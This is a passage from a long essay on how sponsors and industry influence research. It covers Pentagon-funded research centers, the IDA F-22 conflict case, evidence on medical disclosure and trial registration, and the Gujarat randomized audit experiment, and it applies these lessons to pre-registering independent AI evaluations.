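| Agreements of at most five years, renewable after a review | Keeping a center alive out of habit |
| An assessment, in that review, of the center's objectivity and independence | Gradual drift toward any interested party |

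An organizational conflict of interest is a stake held by the research body itself rather than by one of its staff. A further rule, for individuals, dates from the 1992 budget and bars the Pentagon from funding a center if one of the center's trustees also sits on the board of a Pentagon contractor, unless the Pentagon has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy. This exception is large, and it mattered in 2006.

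### How much the sponsor controls

The rules against competing, manufacturing and conflicts of interest all deal with industry, and they are strict. They leave a company few legal ways to buy a center's good opinion. The rules about the sponsor are much less strict, and several increase the sponsor's power.

The sponsor decides whether a center may take outside work, and from whom. The center must make its disclosures to the sponsor but is not required to make them public. Support has to be continuous only so far as it is "consistent with the agency's need", and the agency judges that need. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* requires the agreement or the agency's policies to provide for identifying a center's reserves and planning their use, so even savings of the kind Frank Stanton wanted for RAND are subject to the sponsor's oversight.

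Before renewing a center's agreement, the sponsor assesses whether the center has kept its objectivity and independence, and the head of the sponsoring agency then approves the result. Oddly, this means the agency judges whether its own adviser has been objective about it. The assessment also covers how quickly the center responds and how well it knows the sponsor's needs, so an official who resented a report could rate the center poorly on those points without mentioning the report.

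The ban on organizational conflicts of interest cannot cover a center's financial dependence on its sponsor, even though that dependence gives the center a stake in pleasing the agency. Under the 1984 definition, centers were expected to depend on their sponsors in this way. If that counted as a conflict, nearly every center would be in breach from the day it opened.

Sponsors can also choose the research questions. In 1993 a panel of eleven generals and two senior civilians set the research priorities and budget of Project Air Force, RAND's center for the Air Force. The Pentagon paid for part of its centers' work through separate budget lines, to put some distance between the officials who received the studies and those who decided the funding. But these lines supplied less than a tenth of the Pentagon's spending on its centers, and the sponsoring agency still recommended the amount.

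There are decent reasons to give the sponsor this much control. A center sees classified plans and the confidential data of competing companies, and an agency can hardly allow that without knowing who else the center works for. The center accepts the restrictions in exchange for access, as do the evaluators who now work inside AI companies.

### Does steady support make candor easier?

Defenders of the system argue that a long relationship with a sponsor protects a center's independence. A consulting firm that must win its next contract within months has a strong incentive to please the client, while a center with a five-year agreement can more safely displease its sponsor. Many of these relationships last far longer than five years. One Energy Department laboratory had been operating under the same contract since 1964 when the Congressional Research Service described it in 2017. According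 to the Office of Technology Assessment, a successful center commits itself to its sponsor's objectives but "not always the policies". Federal employees would find this harder, because they might have to judge equipment that their own boss had ordered.

The argument is sound but incomplete. Suppose an unwelcome report raises a center's chance of losing its sponsor by *p*, and the relationship is worth *V* to the center. The center's expected loss from such a report is then *pV*. Long-term support lowers *p*, but the other rules raise *V* by keeping the center from building up business elsewhere. A consulting firm may be more likely to lose a client over an unwelcome report, but it can usually find another. Whether a center has more or less to fear than the firm depends on which effect is larger, and that can't be determined from the rules alone.

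The history suggests that *p* did fall. The Pentagon had 43 centers in 1961 and only six in 1978, so official status was a weak guarantee in those years. It had ten in 1984, the year of the policy letter, and all ten were still centers in 1995. It sponsored ten again in 2017. Few new ones could join them, because Congress had restricted the Pentagon's power to create any. This stability could mean that centers became safe enough to speak freely or that the survivors had learned not to give offense, and a list of centers can't show which.

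The centers' work also seems to have narrowed over the same period. RAND had settled in California partly so that the Air Force could not interrupt it with daily requests. By 1990 the regulation called for centers to offer their sponsors "a quick response capability", in the same sentence that required them to stay objective and independent. The Office of Technology Assessment found that exploratory research had "lost center stage" and that the study centers now mainly supported the military's continuing work. It attributed this partly to the centers' success, since private firms had learned the methods that the centers invented. Even so, this support work leaves a center less time to think of questions its sponsor would not ask.

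### The 1976 plan

In the mid-1970s the Pentagon had to decide whether its centers should have other clients. Malcolm Currie, its director of research and engineering, commissioned a year of studies. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, reported in February 1976 that the centers did good work and needed no further controls. But while Currie was preparing his plan, three of the four congressional committees that oversaw the centers' budgets voted against them, even though the defense budget as a whole was growing.

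The plan that Currie sent to Congress in June imposed further controls after all. It cut the number of centers from nine to six. It required the Aerospace Corporation to stop diversifying and give up its existing civilian work, only seven years after a Secretary of Defense had urged the centers to do more of it. The same restriction applied to MITRE's main office in Massachusetts but not to its Washington office. RAND was by then doing nearly half its work outside defense. The plan let it continue but made its Air Force research a separate center, Project Air Force.

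Aerospace and RAND therefore came out of 1976 with opposite structures. Civilian work had never been more than a fifth of Aerospace's business, and by the mid-1990s it was less than 5 percent. If the Air Force had withdrawn, Aerospace would have had very little work left. At RAND, the restrictions applied only to the federally funded center, not to the corporation that ran it. The current regulation keeps this distinction by banning centers, but not their parent organizations, from competing for contracts. In 1992, the Air Force, the Army, the rest of the national security establishment and domestic research each accounted for about a quarter of RAND's revenue. No single sponsor could have closed RAND, although the military sponsors together could still have done it great harm.

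Comparing the advice RAND and Aerospace gave the Air Force after 1976 would show little about which was franker, because their work was so different. RAND wrote studies of policy and strategy, while Aerospace oversaw the engineering of satellites and rockets, where mistaken reassurance tends to lead to visible failures such as explosions.

The parent structure at least shows that a sponsor can have its own adviser without the adviser's employer depending entirely on that sponsor. This arrangement causes some suspicion, since the corporation's other clients may be the sponsor's rivals. The Air Force complained about this in the 1960s, and RAND now also works for the Army.

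### The University of Rochester's terms

The University of Rochester got better terms from the Navy by asking for them before it signed the contract to run the Center for Naval Analyses. The center does for the Navy roughly what RAND did for the Air Force, and the Franklin Institute, a scientific nonprofit in Philadelphia, had run it since 1962. By 1967 the Navy thought the center's studies were late, unrealistic and not good enough, and it disliked the institute's management changes. It considered RAND and the Stanford Research Institute to replace the institute, then chose Rochester.

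Rochester required that the center spend 23 percent of its budget on research it initiated itself and another 5 percent on research at the university that might be useful to the Navy. The contract, which took effect in August 1967, also gave the center's studies wider distribution and its director higher standing in the Navy's councils. Visiting officers would stay for three years, long enough to take a full part in the work.

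These terms addressed kinds of influence that the federal rules hardly cover. The 23 percent gave the center some say over its questions. Wider distribution made it harder for the Navy to suppress a study, and a director with a place in senior meetings could defend the center's studies. Rochester could probably insist on these terms because it was a university with other income and did not need the Navy, and students were soon demonstrating against the center on its campus. A nonprofit set up to serve the Navy could not have bargained for them.

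The set-aside was a share of the Navy's funding, so a cut in the center's budget would also have cut its independent research, and the set-aside would not have supported the center if the Navy had left. The Office of Technology Assessment does not say what the money paid for, so its account doesn't show whether the center used its freedom to study things the Navy would have avoided.

In May 1983 the Navy told Rochester that it was opening the contract to competition, and Herman Kahn's Hudson Institute took over in October. The Navy's reasons are unclear, and it may simply have wanted better value. But the episode shows how much the terms depended on one contract, since a sponsor that accepts a manager's conditions can later look for a manager with fewer of them.

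### The Institute for Defense Analyses leaves the Pentagon, 1962

For a time, the staff of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) were hard to tell apart from its sponsor's staff, a problem the other centers mostly avoided. Each military service made large claims for its own weapons, so in 1947 the Pentagon set up the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, attached to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to judge them impartially. The group struggled to recruit good scientists, and in 1956 the Pentagon created IDA to supply them.

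A division of IDA then did the group's studies. The group assigned the tasks, arranged access to information, lent military officers to help, and provided a board that reviewed the finished work and controlled its distribution. One man directed both IDA's division and the group's research, so he was in effect his own client. Nobody could be sure whether IDA or the government was responsible for a report. Representative Chester Holifield of California investigated, and late in 1962 the Pentagon and IDA agreed to separate. They would end double appointments and keep the review board out of IDA's daily work.

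Many officers objected strongly, fearing that the studies would become less secure and less responsive to real needs, and that civilians would displace professional soldiers in decisions about weapons. They were partly defending their own influence, but their worry about responsiveness was reasonable, since analysts who never see the people they advise can easily answer the wrong question. A revised decision gave the Pentagon group back part of its control, but IDA's division still moved to offices outside the building.

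Within a short time, the sponsor had recovered some of what it had given up. The Bell Report had praised the independence of nonprofits earlier that year. IDA was already a nonprofit founded by universities, yet the Pentagon group ran its daily work until a congressman's inquiry led to their separation, and only part of that separation survived.

### The F-22 study, 2006

Forty-four years later IDA was in trouble again, this time over its president's ties to industry. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific, became president in November 2003. He was also on the boards of two companies, EDO and Tyco, that supplied parts for the F-22, the Air Force's new fighter. EDO made the launchers that eject missiles from the plane's weapons bays. The watchdog group POGO reported in *Preying On The Taxpayer* that in July 2006 Blair owned 1,787 EDO shares and options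 on 30,000 more.

During Blair's presidency, IDA completed two studies of the F-22. The first, issued in August 2005, estimated what the plane would cost. The second, finished in May 2006, estimated that buying 60 of the planes under a single three-year contract, instead of a new contract each year, would save the government about 2.5 percent, or $225 million to $235 million. In July 2006 the *Washington Post* reported Blair's ties to EDO, and Senator John Warner called the matter "extremely, extremely disturbing", according to Government Executive's *Senator concerned contracting report may have been tainted* (2006). Blair left EDO's board within the week and IDA in September.

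The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest* (2006) found that Blair had broken IDA's rules by not recusing himself from all work on the F-22, but that this had "no impact" on either study. Blair had sat on a senior review group for the cost estimate, though analysts could barely recall what he said there. On the savings study, he signed the order to begin, received progress reports and read the result. Six analysts who had worked on both studies agreed that nobody had changed their numbers. They had their own work to defend, and the investigation relied heavily on what they and Blair said, but it found no evidence that he had affected either study. EDO's share of the F-22 program was also less than half of 1 percent.

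The case may have done no harm, but it shows how the safeguards failed. Blair listed both companies on his disclosure form every year from 2003 to 2006. When IDA was considering him for president, he and the search committee agreed that he would stay out of studies concerning EDO. But when the F-22 work came to IDA, he decided that he could take part, without consulting anyone there. He reasoned that the study was mechanical, that it would not examine EDO separately, and that the sums were small compared with EDO's revenue.

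Someone else should have caught the conflict before a newspaper discovered it. IDA's general counsel collected the trustees' disclosure forms each year and sent a summary to the chairman of the board and to the president, who was the one with the conflict. IDA generally did not let its regular employees serve as directors of companies that its work might affect. According to the general counsel, the Pentagon had approved the institute's conflict policies, as the rule on trustees requires.

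The F-22 case is therefore evidence that the rules do not reliably guard against industry influence. They set a standard clear enough for the Department of Defense Inspector General to say definitely that Blair had breached it. But IDA left Blair to enforce the rules on his own conflict of interest, and disclosure accomplished little because nobody who read his forms told him to step aside.

Pressure from the sponsor got much less attention. By law, the Pentagon had to show that the three-year contract would bring "substantial savings". It formally decided on the contract on December 20, 2005, more than a month before it asked IDA to analyze the savings. The Air Force would normally have done the calculation itself, but time was short and IDA already knew the program. The Air Force relied entirely on IDA's analysis to make the case for savings, and sent its justification to Congress the day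 after IDA finished.

Richard Nelson, an IDA researcher, told senators that the institute's study had found the Air Force's estimate of the savings too high, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stepping Down Anyway*. This is some evidence that a center with steady support can deliver bad news, but the news was mild, and the purchase went ahead on the basis of the study. Lockheed Martin, which built the plane, told Senate offices that IDA had found the contract met all the legal requirements. POGO thinks the company misread the study.

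A finding of no savings at all, however, would have undercut a decision that IDA's main sponsor had already put in the president's budget. The senators who requested the investigation asked about Blair, EDO and how far the Air Force had relied on the study, but not whether IDA would have felt free to report that the contract saved nothing. The federal rules have no clause against a sponsor commissioning an analysis of a decision it has already made.

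## Disclosure and trial registration in medicine

Medicine relies heavily on disclosure, though it did little good in Dennis Blair's case. Journals ask authors who pays them, and since 2014 a federal website has listed what drug companies give to individual American doctors. Unlike defense research, medicine also has thousands of trials that address similar questions under different sponsors, so researchers have been able to measure the influence of money and the effect of some remedies.

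### How sponsorship changes trial results

The standard estimate comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review from Cochrane, an international network that evaluates medical evidence. Andreas Lundh and colleagues last updated the review in 2017. It combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

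Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval, 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a drug worked, 63 or 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* reports that the previous version of the review put the first ratio at 1.24, so the estimate changed little as more evidence came in.

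Cochrane found no difference between the company trials and other trials in how well they randomized patients, followed them up or reported the outcomes they had measured. The company trials were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the bias comes from factors that standard quality checks do not cover. A well-run trial can still favor a company's drug if the company tests it against a placebo or a weak dose of a rival, enrolls the patients most likely to respond, or measures whatever the drug does best.

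Sponsors also handle much of the work themselves. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials from *The Lancet*. Only one trial had academic authors enter the data without the sponsor or a contractor taking part.

Some of the gap may come from which trials sponsors choose to fund. A company has good reason to drop a weak drug before paying for a large trial, while a public funder may prefer questions whose answers are in doubt. Sponsors were not assigned to trials at random, so the ratios combine the effects of these choices with those of influence. But Cochrane also found that conclusions matched results less often in company-sponsored studies. Choosing better drugs would not explain that, because a better drug should improve the results as much as the conclusions.

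### The coin-jar experiment

Disclosure can correct such a bias only if readers know how much to discount. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore used jars of coins to test whether people know this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes the test most fully.

The participants were 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, some acting as advisers and the rest as estimators. They went through six rounds, each with a different jar. Advisers examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read a suggestion from an anonymous adviser, and wrote down a guess. Estimators always earned more for an accurate guess. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the guess was high. In one of the groups with this conflict of interest, estimators also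 saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion, explaining how the adviser was paid.

| Advisers earned more if the guess was | Did the estimator know this? | Average advice | Gap between advice and the adviser's private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

The jars held $18.16 on average, so conflicted advice was $2 too high when the conflict was secret and $6 too high when it was disclosed. Estimators who saw the warning would have had to subtract another $4 from the advice to do as well as those who saw no warning. Cain and his coauthors found that people discount biased advice too little even when they know about the bias, so disclosure can hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

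Cain suggests two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected estimators to discount their advice and raised it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which Cain calls moral licensing.

The estimators were not unusual in failing to adjust. In another experiment, Cain and Moore showed 112 students a figure for the US population that was 50 percent too high or too low, then asked for their own estimates. They repeated this with other topics, and warned some students that whoever supplied the figures wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Students shown higher figures still gave higher estimates, and the warnings made no significant difference.

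A laboratory game with anonymous students leaves out much that might keep a real adviser honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and they argue that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that it tends to do so when the experiment makes it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain argues in the dissertation that most bias in real professions is unconscious. A reader looking for a liar will probably not discount a sincere researcher's claims enough.

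*Biased Advice* (Robertson 2010) repeated and extended the experiment, and may be the most useful follow-up for research funding. Disclosure improved people's guesses when they could also consult an unbiased adviser, although they were poor judges of when they needed one. A warning therefore seems to help most when readers have an independent source to consult, and a field that depends on one sponsor may not have one.

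### How doctors read company-funded trials

Unlike a student guessing at coins, a doctor reading a medical paper can examine the method. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) summarizes an experiment in which Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested how doctors use information about both method and money. The researchers wrote abstracts for made-up trials of three imaginary drugs, describing each trial at three levels of rigor. For each drug and level of rigor, one version named a drug company as the funder, another named the National Institutes of Health (the government's medical research agency), and a third didn't mention funding. Each of 269 internists read three of the 27 resulting abstracts.

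The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones. They were also less willing to believe and act on a company-funded trial, however rigorous it was. This worried Kesselheim's team, who thought a trial's method should determine its credibility.

The Cochrane review supports the doctors' skepticism. If company trials favor the product even when they pass the usual quality checks, readers have reason to consider funding as well as rigor. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* likewise notes that readers cannot see withheld data, unpublished trials or ghostwriting, although nobody knows how large a discount these problems justify. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), written by a physician for NEJM's own blog, also sided with the doctors. Still, someone has to pay for trials, and a general discount lowers the standing of good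 company trials along with bad ones. A useful drug may reach patients later because its maker paid for the evidence.

Disclosing industry funding does not always make doctors more skeptical of a trial. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* describes a similar randomized study of Dutch psychiatrists, in which disclosing company funding made no difference to how they rated the trial. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence.

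Disclosure also does little to help readers choose between papers when every paper has something to disclose. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 25 large heart trials published from 2000 on. About a quarter of the papers had no disclosure section, and all the others listed at least one author who had consulted for industry.

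### Open Payments and prescribing

Disclosure could still work without any readers if people behave better because they expect someone to look. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, part of the 2010 health care law, is one test of this. From August 2013, it made drug and device companies report their payments to doctors, including meals and gifts. The government has published the figures in its Open Payments database since 2014.

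In *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, Li, Wu and colleagues compared 1,249 doctors who practiced on either side of state borders. Massachusetts and Vermont already had disclosure laws, so the federal law should have changed less there than in the neighboring counties of New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island. After companies began reporting payments, new prescriptions for brand-name statins, which lower cholesterol, fell about 7 percent in those neighboring counties relative to the counties across the border. Among the third of doctors whose prescriptions had cost the most before the law, they fell about 15 percent.

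Most of the decline came before the government published anything, and prescribing changed little afterward, so patients looking up their doctors can't have been the main cause. Doctors may have accepted fewer payments, companies may have offered fewer, or doctors may have become more careful. Li and colleagues had no data on payments from before the law, so they could not tell which. The estimate also relies on small numbers, since the doctors newly covered by the law averaged fewer than one new brand-name statin prescription every two months. Because generic prescribing did not rise, some patients may have gone without a drug they needed.

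Studies of the Massachusetts law, which took effect in 2009, suggest the same. *Let the Sunshine In* compares doctors on either side of the state's borders and finds declines in prescriptions for statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics. Matthew Chao and Ian Larkin studied more than 2,700 doctors at the state's academic medical centers and estimated a 4 percent fall in prescriptions for marketed brand-name drugs, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*. But they found no significant change among the doctors who received the most from companies. Similarly, research cited in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* found that under the federal law, average payments barely changed while fewer doctors received larger sums.

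The newest evidence is weaker still. In 2021 the government extended Open Payments to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and similar staff. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these staff with doctors, using records on more than 1.2 million clinicians. The generic share of the staff's prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points more than it did for doctors, a difference the researchers consider too small to matter clinically. Generics already made up about 85 percent of the staff's prescriptions, so there was little room for improvement.

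The advisers in the coin experiment became more biased under disclosure, while the average doctor seems to have improved a little. One likely reason is that the advisers couldn't get rid of their conflict of interest, whereas a doctor can turn down a lunch. If so, disclosure mostly discourages ties that people can easily give up. A research institute that gets most of its money from one sponsor can't give up that tie to avoid embarrassment, so it is more like the doctors who took large payments and kept prescribing as before.

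### Fixing the outcome in advance

Trial registration comes earlier, before the results are known. Researchers enter their plans in a public registry, including the primary outcome, which is the one measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. The entry also describes the trial's purpose and design, who may take part, and the secondary outcomes. A 1997 law created the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and a few years later many major journals began to require registration as a condition of publication.

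The reason for naming one outcome is partly arithmetic. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures *k* unrelated outcomes. By the usual statistical standard, each has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.975^*k*.

If a treatment has no effect, a trial that measures one outcome has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a statistically significant benefit, and a trial that measures 20 independent outcomes has about a 40 percent chance of showing at least one. Real outcomes overlap, which lowers the second figure, but researchers who can choose their main result afterward will still find an apparent benefit fairly often. They may honestly believe that the measure that came out well was the important one all along.

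Kaplan and Irvin looked for this effect in trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. They examined all 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements against heart disease that met their criteria.

| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 (30 trials, none registered before publication) | Published from 2000 on (25 trials, all registered before publication) |
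|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

The share of trials showing a benefit fell from 57 percent to 8 percent. (The one harmful result before 2000 came from the trial that exposed the heart-rhythm drugs.)

Other things besides registration also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, so new treatments had less room to improve outcomes. The institute became more involved in designing trials, and journals asked for fuller reporting. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. For example, the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so the decline was not simply due to more comparisons with active treatments. But they do not claim that registration caused the decline.

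The outcomes that trials measured also changed. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list, about half of the earlier trials measured something other than illness or death, such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with only four of the later ones. Such measures are often easier to improve. But this change does not explain the whole decline, because among the trials that counted illnesses or deaths, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterward.

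The timing of registration is another weakness. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it entered the registry before publication, and 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, so some may have been well under way when they registered.

The best evidence for registration comes from the later trials alone, so it does not depend on comparing two periods. Twelve of the 25 showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the data, almost half of the trials could have reported a success, close to the 57 percent of earlier years.

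However, this is evidence about researchers' freedom more than about sponsors, because a public agency ran the whole program. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the later trials, and at least 21 of those found no benefit, so company involvement did not guarantee a favorable result. It remains unclear whether registration would have as much effect in trials that companies run themselves.

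There are reasons to doubt it. Cochrane found that company trials did not report outcomes more selectively than other trials, and selective reporting is the main problem that registration addresses. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry sponsorship. The results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Full protocols were available for most of the 409, and sponsors did no worse in those trials than in the rest. Successful trials attract more citations, so these percentages are surely too high for trials in general. Even so, publishing the plan does not seem to stop a company from designing a trial that will probably favor it.

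### What an AI evaluator would have to register

Disclosure leaves the research as it was and relies on readers to correct for any bias, while registration removes some of the freedom that lets bias in. An AI evaluator, meaning an outside organization that tests AI models, can disclose who funds it, but its readers must then guess at the size of the bias, as the students with the coin jars did. For registration to work, the evaluator would have to put at least the following on record before seeing any results:

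- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards will be switched on
- the claim it is testing, and the score that would count as a warning
- the tasks, the number of attempts at each, and how to score refusals and crashed runs
- how hard it will try, including the tools, prompts, extra training, staff time and computing power it will use
- what it will publish and when, and whether the company can change the text

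The level of effort matters more in testing AI models than in medicine. A drug company usually hopes that a trial will find an effect, and registration makes it harder to present a chance finding as a real effect. An AI company usually hopes that a test for dangerous abilities will find nothing, and an evaluator can get that result by not trying very hard. Registering the main outcome in advance would not prevent this. The evaluator should therefore also register a check that its test can detect the ability, for instance by running it on a model already known to have it. A donor who fears AI may instead hope that the test finds a dangerous ability, in which case the medical rule applies with little change.

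Publishing the tasks in advance would spoil many tests, because developers could train their models on them. The evaluator could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the task file, a short code that would reveal any later change to the file, and release the tasks themselves afterward. A public register would also show which tests began but never produced a report.

Models do unexpected things, and an evaluator that followed its registered plan too strictly might miss the most important of them. Medical researchers deal with this in trials by reporting secondary outcomes separately, and an evaluator could likewise report surprises as exploratory findings, which need a fresh test. A harder problem is that a company may decide which abilities the evaluator can test, just as a drug company can choose to test its drug against a weak rival. Opponents who agree on a test avoid part of this problem,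 because neither side chooses the question alone.

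## Paying through a common pool: the Gujarat pollution audits and the Health Effects Institute

Even with disclosure and registration, a company can choose and pay its own examiner. This arrangement, called auditee-pays, is standard in accounting and credit rating, and it gives examiners a reason to keep their clients happy. One remedy is to pay examiners from a central pool, so that no interested party pays them directly. Four economists tested such a pool in India by changing who chose and paid the examiners at randomly chosen factories and leaving the arrangement at the other factories unchanged.

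### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995, farmers sued Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie funds evaluations of development programs and supported the experiment.) The state's High Court then ordered the most polluting plants to hire private auditors, who would visit three times a year, measure the pollution in wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

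The court set some safeguards. An audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and it could lose the right to audit if it filed false reports. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The board barely looked at the reports. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did not follow them up.

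### The experiment

Working with the board, Duflo and colleagues took 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile mills, and put about half of them into a new system for 2009 and 2010. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found. The researchers had raised this money for the study.
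- Staff from engineering colleges returned without notice to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the recheck from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, then divided by the pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its readings vary. They averaged the results over six water pollutants and, separately, over three air pollutants. The auditor's score was the mean of the two:

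Δ = (Δ_water + Δ_air) / 2.

An auditor whose readings matched the rechecks exactly would score zero.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Toward the end of the second year, the colleges made the same surprise visits to a sample of these plants so the researchers could compare the two systems. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured emissions at plants in both groups.

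| | Plants that hired their own auditors | Plants with assigned auditors |
|---|---|---|
| False reports that a reading was within the legal limit | 29% of readings | About 5% |
| Average gap between the auditor's reading and the recheck | −0.30 standard deviations | −0.09 |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
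| Emissions in the later survey, compared with the average recheck | +0.08 standard deviations | −0.14 |
| Readings within the limit in the later survey | 57% | 60% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for dust from their boilers, but in the rechecks, 59 percent did. False readings were most often between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

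In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, a reading at a plant in the new system was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance, so the assigned auditors were not simply more honest firms. In cardiology, by contrast, the makers of heart drugs had gained influence by choosing researchers who already agreed with them.

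The plants also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations (standard error 0.10), or 28 percent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomized experiments. This result is less certain than the one on false reports because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings roughly halves the estimated drop. Water pollution accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

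The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants did most of the cleaning up. They had the most to fear from an honest audit, since the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity more than 70 percent of the time when readings exceeded ten times the limit, but rarely when a plant was only slightly over. If the board had not enforced the limit, better audits might have made the reports more accurate without reducing pollution.

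### Which part did the work?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. Every plant in the new system started with a randomly assigned auditor, flat pay for the auditor and rechecks of the auditor's work, and all the auditors began to receive pay for accuracy a year later. The researchers judged their sample too small to test the four changes separately. Testing all 16 combinations would have left about 30 plants for each.

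Each element also seems to depend on the others. Without rechecks, an auditor on flat pay could collect the fee without measuring anything, or take a bribe from the plant. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business, even with rechecks. And if the fee were too low, a randomly assigned auditor could not afford to do the work.

The data contain hints about the effects of individual elements. At plants in the new system, reported pollution fell gradually during the first year, presumably because the plants were cleaning up. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as auditors began to be paid for accuracy. The bonus therefore probably had its own effect, provided nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. Audit firms also became more accurate at plants in the old system after the colleges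 rechecked their work there, which suggests that the firms feared another check.

Neither hint is about the pool itself. The experiment offers no support for changing only the route of payment while companies still choose their examiners and nobody checks the results. Duflo and colleagues thought that higher pay without monitoring would have changed little.

The package seems to have been worth its cost. The researchers put the cost per plant at $1,300, including the equipment that plants bought to reduce pollution, and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also measured only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they were supposed to check.

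### What India adopted

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audits, had to agree to any change and did not do so until 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor the officials can choose. The plants pay a fixed price. As of 2019, the board had not introduced on-site rechecks. A former official told 3ie that it had taken up only the suggestions "which were practicable". Gujarat therefore adopted a version that the experiment had not tested, without the rechecks that were most likely to catch an auditor who invents readings.

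Pollution boards in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but made no changes. Unlike Gujarat, these states had no court order requiring outside audits and no established auditors to reassign.

On August 29, 2025, the national government issued its own Environment Audit Rules. The rules assign auditors at random and bar those with personal or financial ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that they do not address the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid, and that they leave fees to any guidelines the government may issue. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* also criticizes the rules for gaps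 in transparency and for leaving unclear who has authority over what.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, in the United States, has used a common pool to pay for research since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the auto industry set it up to study how vehicle emissions affect people's health. Each had reason to distrust research that the other paid for. Archibald Cox, best known as the first Watergate prosecutor, was the founding chair and served until 2001.

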